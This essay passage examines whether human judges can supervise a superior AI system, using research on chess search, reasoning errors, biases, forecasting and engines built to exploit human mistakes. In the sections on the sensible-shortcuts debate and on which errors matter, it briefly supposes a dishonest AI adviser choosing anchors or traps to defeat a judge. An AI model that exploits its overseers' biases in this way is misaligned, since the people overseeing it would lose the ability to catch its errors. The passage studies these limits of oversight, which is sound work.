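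Some critics object that the estimate leaves out most of what the nervous system does. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the rate would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals that people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, though he accepted the argument for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a brain-implant company with an interest in the question, calculates that it takes about 465 bits a second just to describe a person's posture. It assumes 14 groups of joints, each in one of ten positions, updated ten times a second. The calculation treats all ten positions as equally likely at each update, but a knee that was straight a tenth of a second ago is probably still straight.

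Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies and count only the choices that change the result of a task. They leave open whether people form plans in their heads faster than the measured rate.

Choosing one of 35 legal moves in chess takes just over five bits, so at the estimated 10 bits a second it should take about half a second. Grandmasters often think for minutes, and the bit count leaves out whatever they are doing in that time. Approving or rejecting a machine's move takes one bit at most, so the estimate cannot show that people will do it badly. It is more useful for working out how much a person can read and answer in a day, which matters when AI systems produce work in bulk.

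People seem able to follow only one train of thought at a time, which is a more relevant limit for chess. Zheng and Meister note that even grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Meister told Scientific American that it is a deep mystery why people can't have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. A chess engine can follow many lines at once if it has enough processors.

### Memory and chunks

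A player who follows a line in his head also has to remember the position he has reached. He does this with working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. In a classic article summarised in *Artificial Stupidity*, the psychologist George Miller put its capacity at seven items, give or take two. Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is nearer four when people can't rehearse or group the items.

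Grouping lets people hold more information in mind as a single item. Few people can remember the digits 149217891945 one by one, but someone who knows some history can remember them as the dates 1492, 1789 and 1945. Psychologists call such a group a chunk.

In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist and chess master, studied how strong chess players think. He gave players an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. The grandmasters chose better moves than the weaker players, but they did not look much further ahead or consider many more possibilities. De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. The best players got nearly every piece right, while club players got about half.

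In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon tested whether chess masters simply have better memories. A master, a good club player and a beginner each looked at positions for five seconds, then rebuilt them from memory. When the positions came from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters remember familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns. They tested only three people. Later experiments with more players found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, far less than on real positions.

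This is evidence against a simple version of the premise that people are bad at whatever they did not evolve to do. Nobody evolved to play chess, yet practice lets masters see at a glance what beginners can't hold in mind. But their skill depends on familiar patterns. If a superior system steers the game towards positions that people rarely reach, masters may lose some of their advantage over beginners.

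### The arithmetic of looking ahead

A chess player has about 35 legal moves on a typical turn. To look at every line n ply deep, he would have to examine about 35^n final positions, which is 1,225 for two ply and about 1.5 million for four. In *There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine*, Kasparov (2017) says he could look at two or three positions a second, while Deep Blue could look at 200 million.

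At three positions a second, Kasparov could look at 540 positions in three minutes, too few to cover even two ply. Four ply would take him nearly six days. In the same time as Kasparov's 540 positions, Deep Blue could search 36 billion. Covering seven ply takes about 64 billion, so Deep Blue could search almost seven ply deep.

An engine can search deeper because it does not need to examine every line. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level and is considering another. If it finds one reply to the new move that loses a rook, it can reject that move without examining the other replies. This is called alpha-beta pruning, and it never changes which move the engine chooses. If the engine looks at the best moves first, it has to examine only about the square root of the full number of positions. By examining 36 billion positions, Deep Blue would then search to a depth of about 13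 ply.

People leave out far more lines than that, and they do so less safely. If Kasparov considered only three moves at each turn, he could look nearly six ply ahead with his 540 positions. But he would ignore 32 of the 35 legal moves without working out what follows them. If the machine's move is one of those 32, looking deeper at the other three won't help him find it.

Because the number of lines multiplies with every ply, a huge advantage in speed gives only a modest advantage in depth. Deep Blue looked at about 67 million times as many positions as Kasparov did, enough to search about five more ply exhaustively. Kasparov says they still "competed equally". His choice of which lines to examine and his judgment of the resulting positions must have made up for most of the difference.

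### Complexity and the clock in professional games

Researchers can now use chess engines to measure how well professionals cope with limits on how fast they think and how far they look ahead. In *On the Causes and Consequences of Deviations from Rational Behavior*, Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020) analysed 106,391 tournament moves by players rated at least 2500.

The researchers also restricted the engine Stockfish to a rating of about 2700, close to that of the players, and had it choose a move in every position. This helped them separate human weaknesses, such as tiredness, from a general lack of playing strength, which they could not have done by comparing the players only with a much stronger engine. A stronger version of Stockfish then scored the player's move and the restricted engine's move. On 60% of moves, the two did equally well.

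In more complex positions, people did better than the restricted engine more often, and also did worse more often. Zegners and colleagues measured complexity by how long the strong engine needed to search to a fixed depth. For every ten extra seconds, the person's chance of doing better than the restricted engine rose by 1.2 percentage points, and the chance of doing worse rose by 1.5. Complexity therefore seems to hinder an engine of human strength about as much as it hinders a person.

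Time pressure hurt play more. With an extra hour left on the clock, players were 3.9 percentage points more likely to do better than the restricted engine and 2.5 points less likely to do worse. Compared with players in level positions, those ahead by more than half a pawn were 7.9 points more likely to do worse than the engine, perhaps because they chose safe moves over the best ones.

Players who thought longer about a move tended to choose a worse one. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022), a later study of 80,359 moves, found that each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a drop of 1.6 percentage points in the chance of playing the engine's best move. The estimate accounts for the time left, the complexity of the position and the gap between the best and next-best moves.

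Players decide for themselves how long to think, and they stop early when the right move seems obvious, so this pattern doesn't show that thinking makes moves worse. Sunde and colleagues give a similar explanation. An engine's measure of complexity can't fully capture what a person finds hard, so many of the positions that players thought about for a long time were probably harder than the data suggest. Among moves that took equally long, players with more time left chose better, by about 3.6 points for an extra hour.

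Researchers have to set how long people think in order to measure how an extra minute of thought affects performance. Zegners and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Moxley and others, which they say found that people perform better with more time to deliberate.

### Strong chess with little or no search

Speed is not the only reason machines win at chess, since an engine can beat another that examines far more positions. In results that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, winning 155 and losing 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth of Stockfish's 60 million, and used a neural network to evaluate positions and choose which lines to follow. But AlphaZero still examined positions some 20,000 times faster than Kasparov, so this result does not show how well a machine can play at human speed.

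Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a neural network to play chess without explicit search. They took positions from 10 million human games, had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, and trained the network to predict these estimates. To play, the network rates every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without working through any replies. On the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people at blitz (fast chess), which is grandmaster level. Against other programs it reached only 2299, another sign that a rating means little outside the group of opponents it comes from.

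A later network from the Leela Chess Zero project also plays without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that the network won all five games against a person rated above 2100, though five games against one opponent are weak evidence of its strength.

Search still makes a large difference. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament between programs, Leela's networks reached a rating of at most 2418 without search. With 400 simulated continuations per move, Leela reached 2858. By the Elo formula, the weaker version would score about 7% against the stronger one. Engines that search quickly also remain at the top of the ratings. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela.

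But 400 positions is a small number, about as many as Kasparov could look at in three minutes. With roughly that many, Leela plays far better than it does without search. Even without search, its networks were about as strong in the tournament as the network that reached grandmaster level on Lichess. Its advantage over people must therefore come largely from how well it evaluates positions and chooses among lines.

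Speed still matters because it helped produce that evaluation. Labelling the training positions for Ruoss and colleagues took Stockfish the equivalent of 8,864 days, or about 24 years, of continuous running. The AlphaZero networks in their comparison had trained on 44 million games. A professional who played 100 games a year would need 440,000 years to play as many. Even with unlimited time for a single move, a human judge would still lack most of the experience behind the machine's evaluation.

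### What more time can repair

Extra time helps a judge most when he knows exactly what to check and only has to get through it. The forced mate in four has 27,000 lines, and at three positions a second he could look at all the final positions in two and a half hours. He could use a board and written notes instead of keeping the lines in his head. A mate in eight with almost 22 billion lines would take him more than 200 years, unless he could rule out most of them.

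More time is much less useful for rating a quiet move that leads to no immediate checkmate or capture. A judge who gets three hours instead of three minutes can look at 60 times as many positions, but this adds only a little more than one ply to an exhaustive search, or nearly four if he considers three moves at each turn. He must then evaluate the positions he reaches, and if he misunderstands positions of that type, he may come to the same wrong verdict after three hours, with more confidence.

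Engines can fail in this way too. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a game in which Leela escaped from a lost position by building a fortress, a defence that the stronger side can't break through. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still evaluated its position as seven pawns ahead. Its estimate stayed above three pawns, which corresponds to a better than 99% chance of winning, for more than 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. A person who recognised the fortress could have judged the position correctly without searching.

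Letting a judge work until his verdict stops changing is one way to tell whether he was short of time. If the verdict is still wrong, he has probably either misjudged the positions he reached or left out an important line of play. If he left out a line, an adviser who showed it to him might help more than another three hours would.

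## Human reasoning errors and mistaken pictures of the world

More time does not help a judge who makes the same mistake however long they think. Two premises of the argument against human judges concern such mistakes. One is that human minds evolved for narrow tasks, and the other is that people reason with biases and wrong models of the world. Psychologists have found many errors, but mostly in people who were new to the task and got no feedback.

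### The four-card problem

In 1966 the British psychologist Peter Wason introduced a puzzle now called the selection task. Four cards on a table show A, B, 2 and 5, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that any card with an A has a 2 on its other side. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether these four obey the rule?

The correct cards to turn over are the A and the 5. An A behind the 5 would break the rule. The 2 doesn't need to be turned over, because the rule allows any letter behind it. Most people choose only the A, or the A and the 2.

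*The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) combined 228 experiments. Among responses that gave one of the four regularly reported answers, 19% were correct when the rule was abstract and 29% when it concerned an everyday subject such as travel. For deontic rules, which concern what people may or must do, 64% were correct. One such rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 19.

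Someone checking a claimed forced mate has a similar problem. He needs to look for replies that might let Black escape, and he learns little from replies that obviously lead to mate. People can learn to do this. In 1970, Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason let people choose one item after another and gave them feedback each time. Nearly all started with items like the 2 but soon switched to items like the 5.

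### Are people built to catch cheats?

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, thought the subject of the rule mattered most. People have traded favours throughout their evolution, and anyone who could not spot cheats would have lost out. Natural selection should therefore have produced a mental mechanism for spotting people who take a benefit without giving anything in return.

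Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, tested this on Harvard students with rules they could not have met before. One rule was that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one version, eating cassava root was a privilege that men had to earn with a tattoo. In another, the rule merely described what people did. Of 24 students, 75% chose the right cards when the rule governed a privilege and 21% when it was a description. In a second experiment, about a private exchange, the figures were 71% and 25%.

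Cosmides then reversed the rule, so that if a man has a tattoo, he eats cassava root. Logically, the cards to check are now the tattooed man and the man who is not eating cassava, but a cheat is still someone who eats it without a tattoo. Of the students, 67% chose the cards that could expose a cheat, and only 4% chose the logically correct ones. The privilege story had led students to look for cheats without making them more logical.

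A later paper, *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence* (Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby, 2010), reports that people look for violations mainly when these could reveal someone who means to cheat, and much less when a violation would be accidental or would not benefit the violator. It also mentions that the Shiwiar of the Ecuadorian Amazon perform well, which counts against the idea that people learn the skill from Western schools or markets.

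Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, argue instead that people hardly reason about the cards and choose whichever ones seem relevant. In one example, a prince claimed that everyone of working age in his country had a job. This made readers think of the unemployed, and 70% chose the right cards, although nobody in the story was cheating. When the prince claimed that people over 65 had no job, only 25% chose correctly.

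People can find it hard to check even a deontic rule, which states what someone must or may do. Sperber and Girotto describe an experiment about a rule that travellers to East Africa must have a cholera vaccination. When the rule was in force, 62% of participants chose the right cards. When it had lapsed and participants had to check whether misinformed travellers had followed it anyway, only 15% chose correctly.

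Cosmides and her colleagues reply that a specialised mechanism can handle problems where cheating is possible, while a more general one handles the rest. This would explain both the prince and the cassava root, so it is hard to decide between the two theories using the selection task. Ragni and colleagues count at least 15 theories of the task and call the number embarrassing. They favour one in which people differ in how well they see the importance of counterexamples, but according to a critique quoted in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), their model often fails to fit the data.

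If Cosmides is right, people have a talent for catching cheats, but it will not help supervisors check a chess move. If Sperber and Girotto are right, a better question may be enough to help them. Instead of asking a judge whether a move forces mate, one could ask for a reply that escapes it.

### Learning what nobody evolved to do

Neither theory sets a limit on what people can learn. Writing is only about 5,000 years old and calculus less than 400, so natural selection can hardly have prepared people specifically for either. Even Cosmides and colleagues accept that the mind contains a few general-purpose tools. Using these tools and what earlier generations wrote down, people have learned to prove theorems about infinite sets and to predict eclipses.

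In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) argues that most people's understanding of how things work is coarse and full of gaps, and that scientists may not be so different. Science works anyway because scientists have learned to draw on what others understand, just as a doctor can use an MRI scanner without being able to build one.

The premise that human minds evolved to be narrow is therefore weak as a claim about what humanity can come to understand, but it is stronger when applied to a single judge who has an afternoon to decide. Other people can help him only if one of them already knows what he needs to know, and if a superior system has found something new, there may be no such person.

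### Wrong ideas about moving objects

People can have mistaken models of the world even where they have a lifetime of experience, as they do with moving objects. Around 1980, Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green of Johns Hopkins University showed 47 students diagrams of a curved tube lying flat and asked them to draw the path of a ball shot out of it. The ball goes straight once it leaves the tube, but many students drew a curve, including some who had studied physics. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* compared their answers with the medieval belief that a moving body carries an "impetus" that gradually runs out.

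The result has replicated. Jennings and Davies (2017), in *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, report that in earlier studies an average of about 36% of participants predicted a curved path, as did 49% of those with no formal training in physics. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that up to half of their participants made a different mistake, thinking that a thrown ball would keep speeding up after it left the hand.

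People who draw the wrong path for a ball leaving a tube often act as if they knew the right one. Jennings and Davies asked one group to draw the path and another to catch a real ball as it came out of the tube. The catchers made far fewer errors. Seeing the real tube did not help a third group, who only had to choose among drawn paths. Each group had fewer than 25 people.

In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul gave 32 students three tasks about a ball swinging on a cord. In one, the students moved a bucket to catch the ball after a knife cut the cord. In another, they chose when to cut the cord so that the ball fell into a fixed bucket. They could not see the ball fall. A model with correct physics and some random error best described 75% of the students in these two tasks. In the third task, the same students drew the ball's path on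 paper, and only 22% got it roughly right.

Recognising the right answer can also be easier than producing it. In Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson's *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories in the presence and absence of motion* (1985), adults were better at picking out the ball's true path when they saw it moving than when they saw still pictures. This is encouraging for supervision, but Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992) found that seeing the motion helps less when the system is more complex.

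More realistic displays do not always help either. In five experiments for *Tangled Physics* (2024), people judged which of two knots would take more force to undo. They could not tell strong knots from weak ones in photographs or videos, or even with diagrams of how the rope ran. Some correctly described the difference between two knots but still could not say which was stronger. They failed even though they only had to compare two knots and could see all the relevant information.

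### Thinking one understands

A judge with a mistaken picture of the world can ask for help if he knows that he doesn't understand. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported 12 studies showing that people often don't realize when they don't understand something. In the first, Yale graduate students rated how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again, this time lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

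The illusion mainly affects explanations of how things work. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) points out that adults rate their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately. People can quickly test whether they know the capital of Peru, but someone who can picture a zip may never notice that he can't say what the slider does.

The drop in ratings has replicated well, but researchers disagree about what follows from it. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. People may therefore be learning that they overestimate their understanding in general, as well as finding a gap in what they know about the thing they explained. A 2013 study claimed that explaining a policy also made people's political views more moderate.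 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio failed to reproduce that effect in 2021, although explaining still lowered people's ratings of their understanding.

Experts may also mistake a feeling of understanding for actual understanding. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientists can, but the argument is based on an analogy with the laboratory results, not on measurements of scientists.

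### Delays and accumulation

An air conditioner would baffle someone from the thirteenth century because it depends on physics they don't know, but people can also misjudge a system when they know every rule. John Sterman of MIT studied this in 1989 with the beer distribution game. Four players run a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place orders with their own supplier, but beer takes several weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar a week.

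Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week for the rest of the game. This one change is enough to cause large swings in orders and stock. In the 11 games Sterman analysed, teams spent on average about ten times as much as they would have with a well-chosen ordering rule.

Sterman traced most of this to players ignoring beer that was already on its way. Suppose a shopkeeper is four cases short and deliveries take four weeks. If he orders four extra cases every week until the first ones arrive, he will get 16 extra cases to cover a shortage of four. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue found in 2006 that orders still swung too widely even when players knew in advance how customer demand would vary.

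In an even simpler task, people see a graph of how many shoppers enter and leave a store each minute, and have to say when the most shoppers were inside. The number inside grows whenever more people enter than leave, so it peaks when the two lines cross. Many people instead choose the minute when the most shoppers came in, or when the gap between the lines was widest. In 2009 Matthew Cronin, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Sterman reported that fewer than half of a highly educated group found the peak. The error persisted with different graphs and simpler data.

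The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner used larger simulations. In one, twelve people had complete power over an imaginary East African region called Tanaland for ten simulated years. Many improved its medicine and food supply at first, then caused a famine when the population and herds outgrew the available land and water. In another simulation, people used a dial to control the temperature of a cold store, which responded only after a delay. They tended to turn the dial too far, see no effect, turn it further and overshoot.

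These results support the premise about world models more strongly than the drawings of balls do, because the errors appear in what people do as well as in what they say. But most participants played only once or a few times, while a brewery manager has years to learn. Participants also had to run the system themselves, whereas a supervisor who only reviews a plan could ask for a simulation of it and look at the result, if he can trust the simulation.

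### Biases of a judge

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In a 1960 experiment, Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Students who suspected that the numbers had to rise by two tried triples like 8, 10, 12, which fitted both their guess and the actual rule. Only six students found the right rule without first announcing a wrong one.

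Other researchers have often reproduced this result, but it does not always show bad reasoning. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that testing cases one expects to fit a rule is usually a sensible strategy. If the real rule had been narrower than the students thought, their tests would soon have exposed the mistake.

Michelle Cowley and Ruth Byrne found in 2004 that chess masters were good at finding replies that refuted their own plans, while weaker players tended to expect replies that suited them. But when Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet (2008) showed strong players a position with a familiar five-move mate and a less familiar three-move mate, many found only the familiar one. These players said they were looking for something better, but an eye tracker showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the familiar mate. When the researchers changed the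 position so that this mate no longer worked, players found the shorter one.

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported spinning a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asking people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Anchoring is one of the most reliable effects in psychology. Many Labs, a 2014 project that retested 13 effects with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, found strong anchoring in all four of its anchoring questions.

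People can be overconfident about their ability, their rank among others or the precision of their knowledge. Don Moore and Paul Healy showed in 2008 that on hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own score but think that others did better. The most consistent finding is that people overrate the precision of their knowledge. When they give a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the range often contains it only about half the time.

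Tournament chess players tend to overestimate their strength, even though their ratings are public and constantly updated. Patrick Heck, Daniel Benjamin, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris surveyed 3,388 of them for a paper published in 2025. On average, the players thought their true strength was 89 Elo points above their rating. By the Elo formula, this means they expected to score 62.5% against someone with the same rating. The best players judged themselves accurately, and the weakest overrated themselves most.

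Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more predictable once people know it. In a study published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them its supposed outcome. Those students thought that outcome had been more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations, and Jieying Chen, Gilad Feldman and colleagues reproduced Fischhoff's result in 2021. A supervisor with this bias learns too little from his failures because he later believes he had expected them.

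### Thinking about what others think

Judging a strategic move often means working out what each side expects of the other. Economists measure this with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the person closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best choice is about 33, which takes one level of reasoning. A player who expects the others to reason this far should choose two-thirds of 33, or 22. The next levels give about 15 and 10. If everyone reasons without limit and expects the same of everyone else, they all choose 0.

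In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, the average first guess was about 37, and hardly anyone chose a number near 0. When the Danish newspaper *Politiken* ran the game in 2005 with more than 19,000 readers, the average was about 32. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong (2004) estimated from many games that people take an average of about one and a half steps of reasoning.

Someone who guesses 22 may be able to think further but expect the others to stop at 33. In *Politiken*'s game, that expectation would have been almost exactly right. Marina Agranov and colleagues (2012) found that students chose lower numbers when they expected to play against people with more training in game theory, so people can reason further when they think their opponents will.

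Christoph Bühren and Björn Frank (2010) had more than 6,000 chess players play the game. Grandmasters did much the same as everyone else, even when playing against others of their own strength. Their skill at calculating many moves ahead in chess apparently doesn't carry over to a guessing game. A judge's record in one domain is therefore weak evidence of how well they will do in another.

### Errors or sensible shortcuts?

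The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to treating results like these as a list of human defects. He argues that a simple rule is good or bad only relative to the environment where people use it, a view he calls ecological rationality. Many laboratory errors, he argues, appear because experimenters present problems in a form that people rarely meet.

Suppose a reviewer tries to spot traps among an AI adviser's moves. If 1% of the moves are traps, and he flags 80% of the traps and 9.6% of the sound moves, then only about 8% of the moves he flags are traps, though many people would guess about 80%. Out of 1,000 moves, he flags eight of the ten traps and about 95 of the 990 sound moves, so only eight of about 103 flagged moves are traps.

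Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage found in 1995 that counts like these raised the share of correct answers to such problems from 16% to 46%. The benefit has replicated, but most people still get the answer wrong. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that the average share of correct answers was 4% with percentages and 24% with counts.

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths defend human judgement in another way. In a 2020 paper, they set out resource-rational analysis, a method for working out the best way to think when time and mental effort are limited. They and their colleagues explain anchoring by proposing that a person starts from the anchor and adjusts his estimate step by step. Each step removes part of the remaining error but takes time, so he stops when another step isn't worth the effort.

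For example, suppose an anchor is 40 points from the right answer and each step halves the error. If the effort of a step counts as much as one point of error, the total of error and effort after *n* steps is 40 × (1/2)^n + n. This is lowest after five steps, when the estimate is still 1.25 points off. If a step counts as much as four points, it is best to stop after three, with an error of five points. The remaining bias comes from saving effort, and it should shrink when accuracy matters more.

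This is a good defence of people's competence in everyday life, but it is less reassuring about supervision. A shortcut can be the best use of limited time on everyday problems and still fail badly on problems chosen to defeat it. If a dishonest adviser knows that a judge will stop after three steps, he can choose an anchor too far from the right answer for three steps to reach it.

### Training, scoring and pooling

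The right kind of practice reduces some errors. In a 20-year study published in 2005, Philip Tetlock found that 284 experts on politics and economics predicted events less accurately, on average, than simple rules that extended existing trends. In 2011 he and Barbara Mellers entered a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency. Over four years, thousands of volunteers on their team, the Good Judgment Project, estimated the probabilities of events such as elections and border clashes.

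The tournament scored forecasts with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 80% gets 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% gets 0.25 either way, so unjustified confidence worsens a forecaster's score.

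Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions. Less than an hour of training in probability and common biases improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with no training, and the advantage appeared in each of the four years. Forecasters who worked in teams also did better than those who worked alone. Each year the project put roughly the top 2% into teams of "superforecasters", and most of them continued to do well, which luck alone would not explain.

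Pooling the forecasts helped further. The project averaged them, giving more weight to people with good records, then moved the average closer to 0% or 100%. This last step makes sense if forecasters know different things. When five people each have a different reason to think an event is 70% likely, their combined reasons may justify a forecast above 70%.

So biased reasoning can be partly corrected, at least on questions that get clear answers within months. A supervisor of an AI system may never learn whether a plan he approved was a mistake, and then nobody can score his judgment. The forecasters also had an advantage he may lack, because nobody trying to make them wrong had chosen the events they predicted.

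### Which errors matter to which task

Reasoning too few levels ahead hurts people's predictions most when a system's move depends on what it expects its opponent to do. This error should matter less in chess, where both sides see the whole board, than in poker or diplomacy. The illusion of explanatory depth hardly matters when predicting moves, because people soon find out if they were wrong.

Anchoring and overconfidence are bigger problems for rating. If a judge sees a system's estimate that its move is worth three pawns, he will probably rate the move closer to three than he would have alone. His rating is an independent check on the system only if he writes down his own number first. When rating economic or military plans, he is also likely to misjudge delays and how quantities accumulate, which matter much less in rating a chess position.

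When a judge compares two options, anchoring does little harm if it raises both ratings equally, but the first good idea the judge sees can seriously mislead him, as it did the players who missed the shorter mate. The knot experiments also show that comparison fails when a judge doesn't know which difference matters. Showing him both options more clearly will not help.

When a person checks an AI's stated reason for a move, the main dangers are that he looks only for support and that he feels he understands the reason when he doesn't. The remedies are simple. He can search for a reply that refutes the reason, and he can explain each step in his own words before he approves it. This can be enough for a forced mate in chess, because he knows all the rules. It is not enough if the reason depends on a fact about the world that he is wrong about.

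A trap can use any of these errors, even one the judge rarely makes. If people have a special ability to catch cheats, it may help a judge here, but Cosmides and colleagues found that people don't look for cheating when the situation seems to make it difficult. A supervisor who believes his safeguards already rule out dishonest advice may be the least likely to notice it.

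## How far machines outplay people at chess and Go

The argument against human judges assumes, among other things, that machines already outplay the best people at games of strategy. This assumption is the easiest to test because games have undisputed results. In chess and Go, machines now beat people so reliably on equal terms that the best measure of the gap is how big a head start a person needs.

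### From Deep Blue to current ratings

In 1997 Deep Blue, a supercomputer, beat Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. Within a couple of decades, programs on consumer hardware had matched it, as Joshi recounts in *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on how chess engines search.

Machines took longer to outplay people at Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Other programs soon did even better, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022). ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. KataGo, which anyone can download, then beat ELF OpenGo, and has since had about thirty times as much training.

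The highest chess rating any person has reached is 2882, while Stockfish was rated 3652 in April 2026. Current players are rated a little below the human record. Magnus Carlsen still led the world list in September 2026, according to Kommersant's *Кошмарный слон*. Kommersant's *Без сомнений в узбеке*, a preview of that November's world championship match, lists the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, at 2782, fourth in the world, and the champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, at 2710, 26th in the world.

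The highest human rating on record is 770 points below Stockfish's, though the two scales are hard to compare. The top engines are much closer to one another. In April 2026, Stockfish won the final of a leading engine championship 59–41 (Uski 2026, *TCEC S29 Superfinal*), which corresponds to a lead of about 63 rating points.

### An amateur against Stockfish

In an odds game, the stronger side starts with pieces missing. In 2023 titotal, who estimates his rating at about 1100, played Stockfish 14 this way at the strongest setting on Lichess, with the engine taking a second per move.

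He lost only one game in ten when Stockfish played without its queen, and they won two games each when it played without its two bishops. Without a rook, Stockfish beat him about 20 times before he managed a draw, and he needed about 30 more games to get a win. He also tried a few games with Stockfish missing a knight and lost them all.

Players usually count a queen as nine points, a rook as five, a bishop or knight as three and a pawn as one. Stockfish played without its queen, so titotal started with 39 points against 30. He avoided complications and exchanged pieces whenever he could. Once all the bishops and knights were gone, he would have 27 points against 18. His advantage would grow from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to attack with.

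The missing rook helped him much less than the two missing bishops, although a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. A rook usually stays in the corner during the opening, so at first he was playing Stockfish on almost level terms. By the time he could use his extra rook, he had often lost most of his lead.

A handicap is worth more to a stronger player. When titotal was a child, his father used to play him without a queen and still win. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, values an extra knight at about 1,000 rating points for an international master (the title below grandmaster), but at perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece by accident.

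### Why Stockfish is bad at giving odds

These results understate what a machine can do with pieces missing, because Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly. Without a queen, it is losing whatever it plays, so it picks the move that does least badly against those replies, even if another move would give a person far more trouble.

Suppose an engine can choose between two moves. The safe move gives it an expected score of 0.2 whatever the opponent does. The tricky move gives it 0.1 if the opponent finds the right reply and 0.6 otherwise. Stockfish would choose the safe move. But against a person who finds the right reply only 30% of the time, the tricky move has an expected score of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.45.

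Volunteers associated with Leela Chess Zero have built programs that look for such moves. They began with a setting called contempt, which makes Leela treat its opponent as weaker. According to *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, they later got much better results by training networks for particular handicaps. In *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*, Marcogio9 (2024) explains that in the training games, Leela played without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human play. The network could therefore learn which positions lead people into mistakes.

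Oddly, the programs still played worse when they searched too much. Leela follows one line of play after another, returning more often to moves that have turned out well for the side making them. A longer search is more likely to find the opponent's right reply, even one a person would miss, so Leela rejects its best tricks. In Joshi's test against a fixed opponent, Leela without its queen won 35% of games when it examined 800 positions a move, but only 25% when it examined 20,000.

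Joshi's solution lets the imaginary opponent keep making mistakes. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the search freezes the share of visits each reply gets. If it has followed a natural-looking capture seven times out of ten, it will follow that capture on about 70% of later visits, even if further search shows that the capture loses. It searches its own moves normally. With this change, Leela won 58% of games at 800 positions a move and 82% at 20,000. Joshi reports a gain of about 150 rating points against people online.

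A Lichess article, *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, compares this approach to rock-paper-scissors. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time can't be beaten on average, but gains nothing against an opponent who always plays rock. Playing paper every time would beat that opponent, but a cleverer one could switch to scissors.

In one of the article's chess examples, Leela retreats a knight to avoid an exchange. This is clearly not the best move, but it keeps the game complicated. Leela also chooses pawn structures that people rarely see, where a master's memory for familiar patterns helps less.

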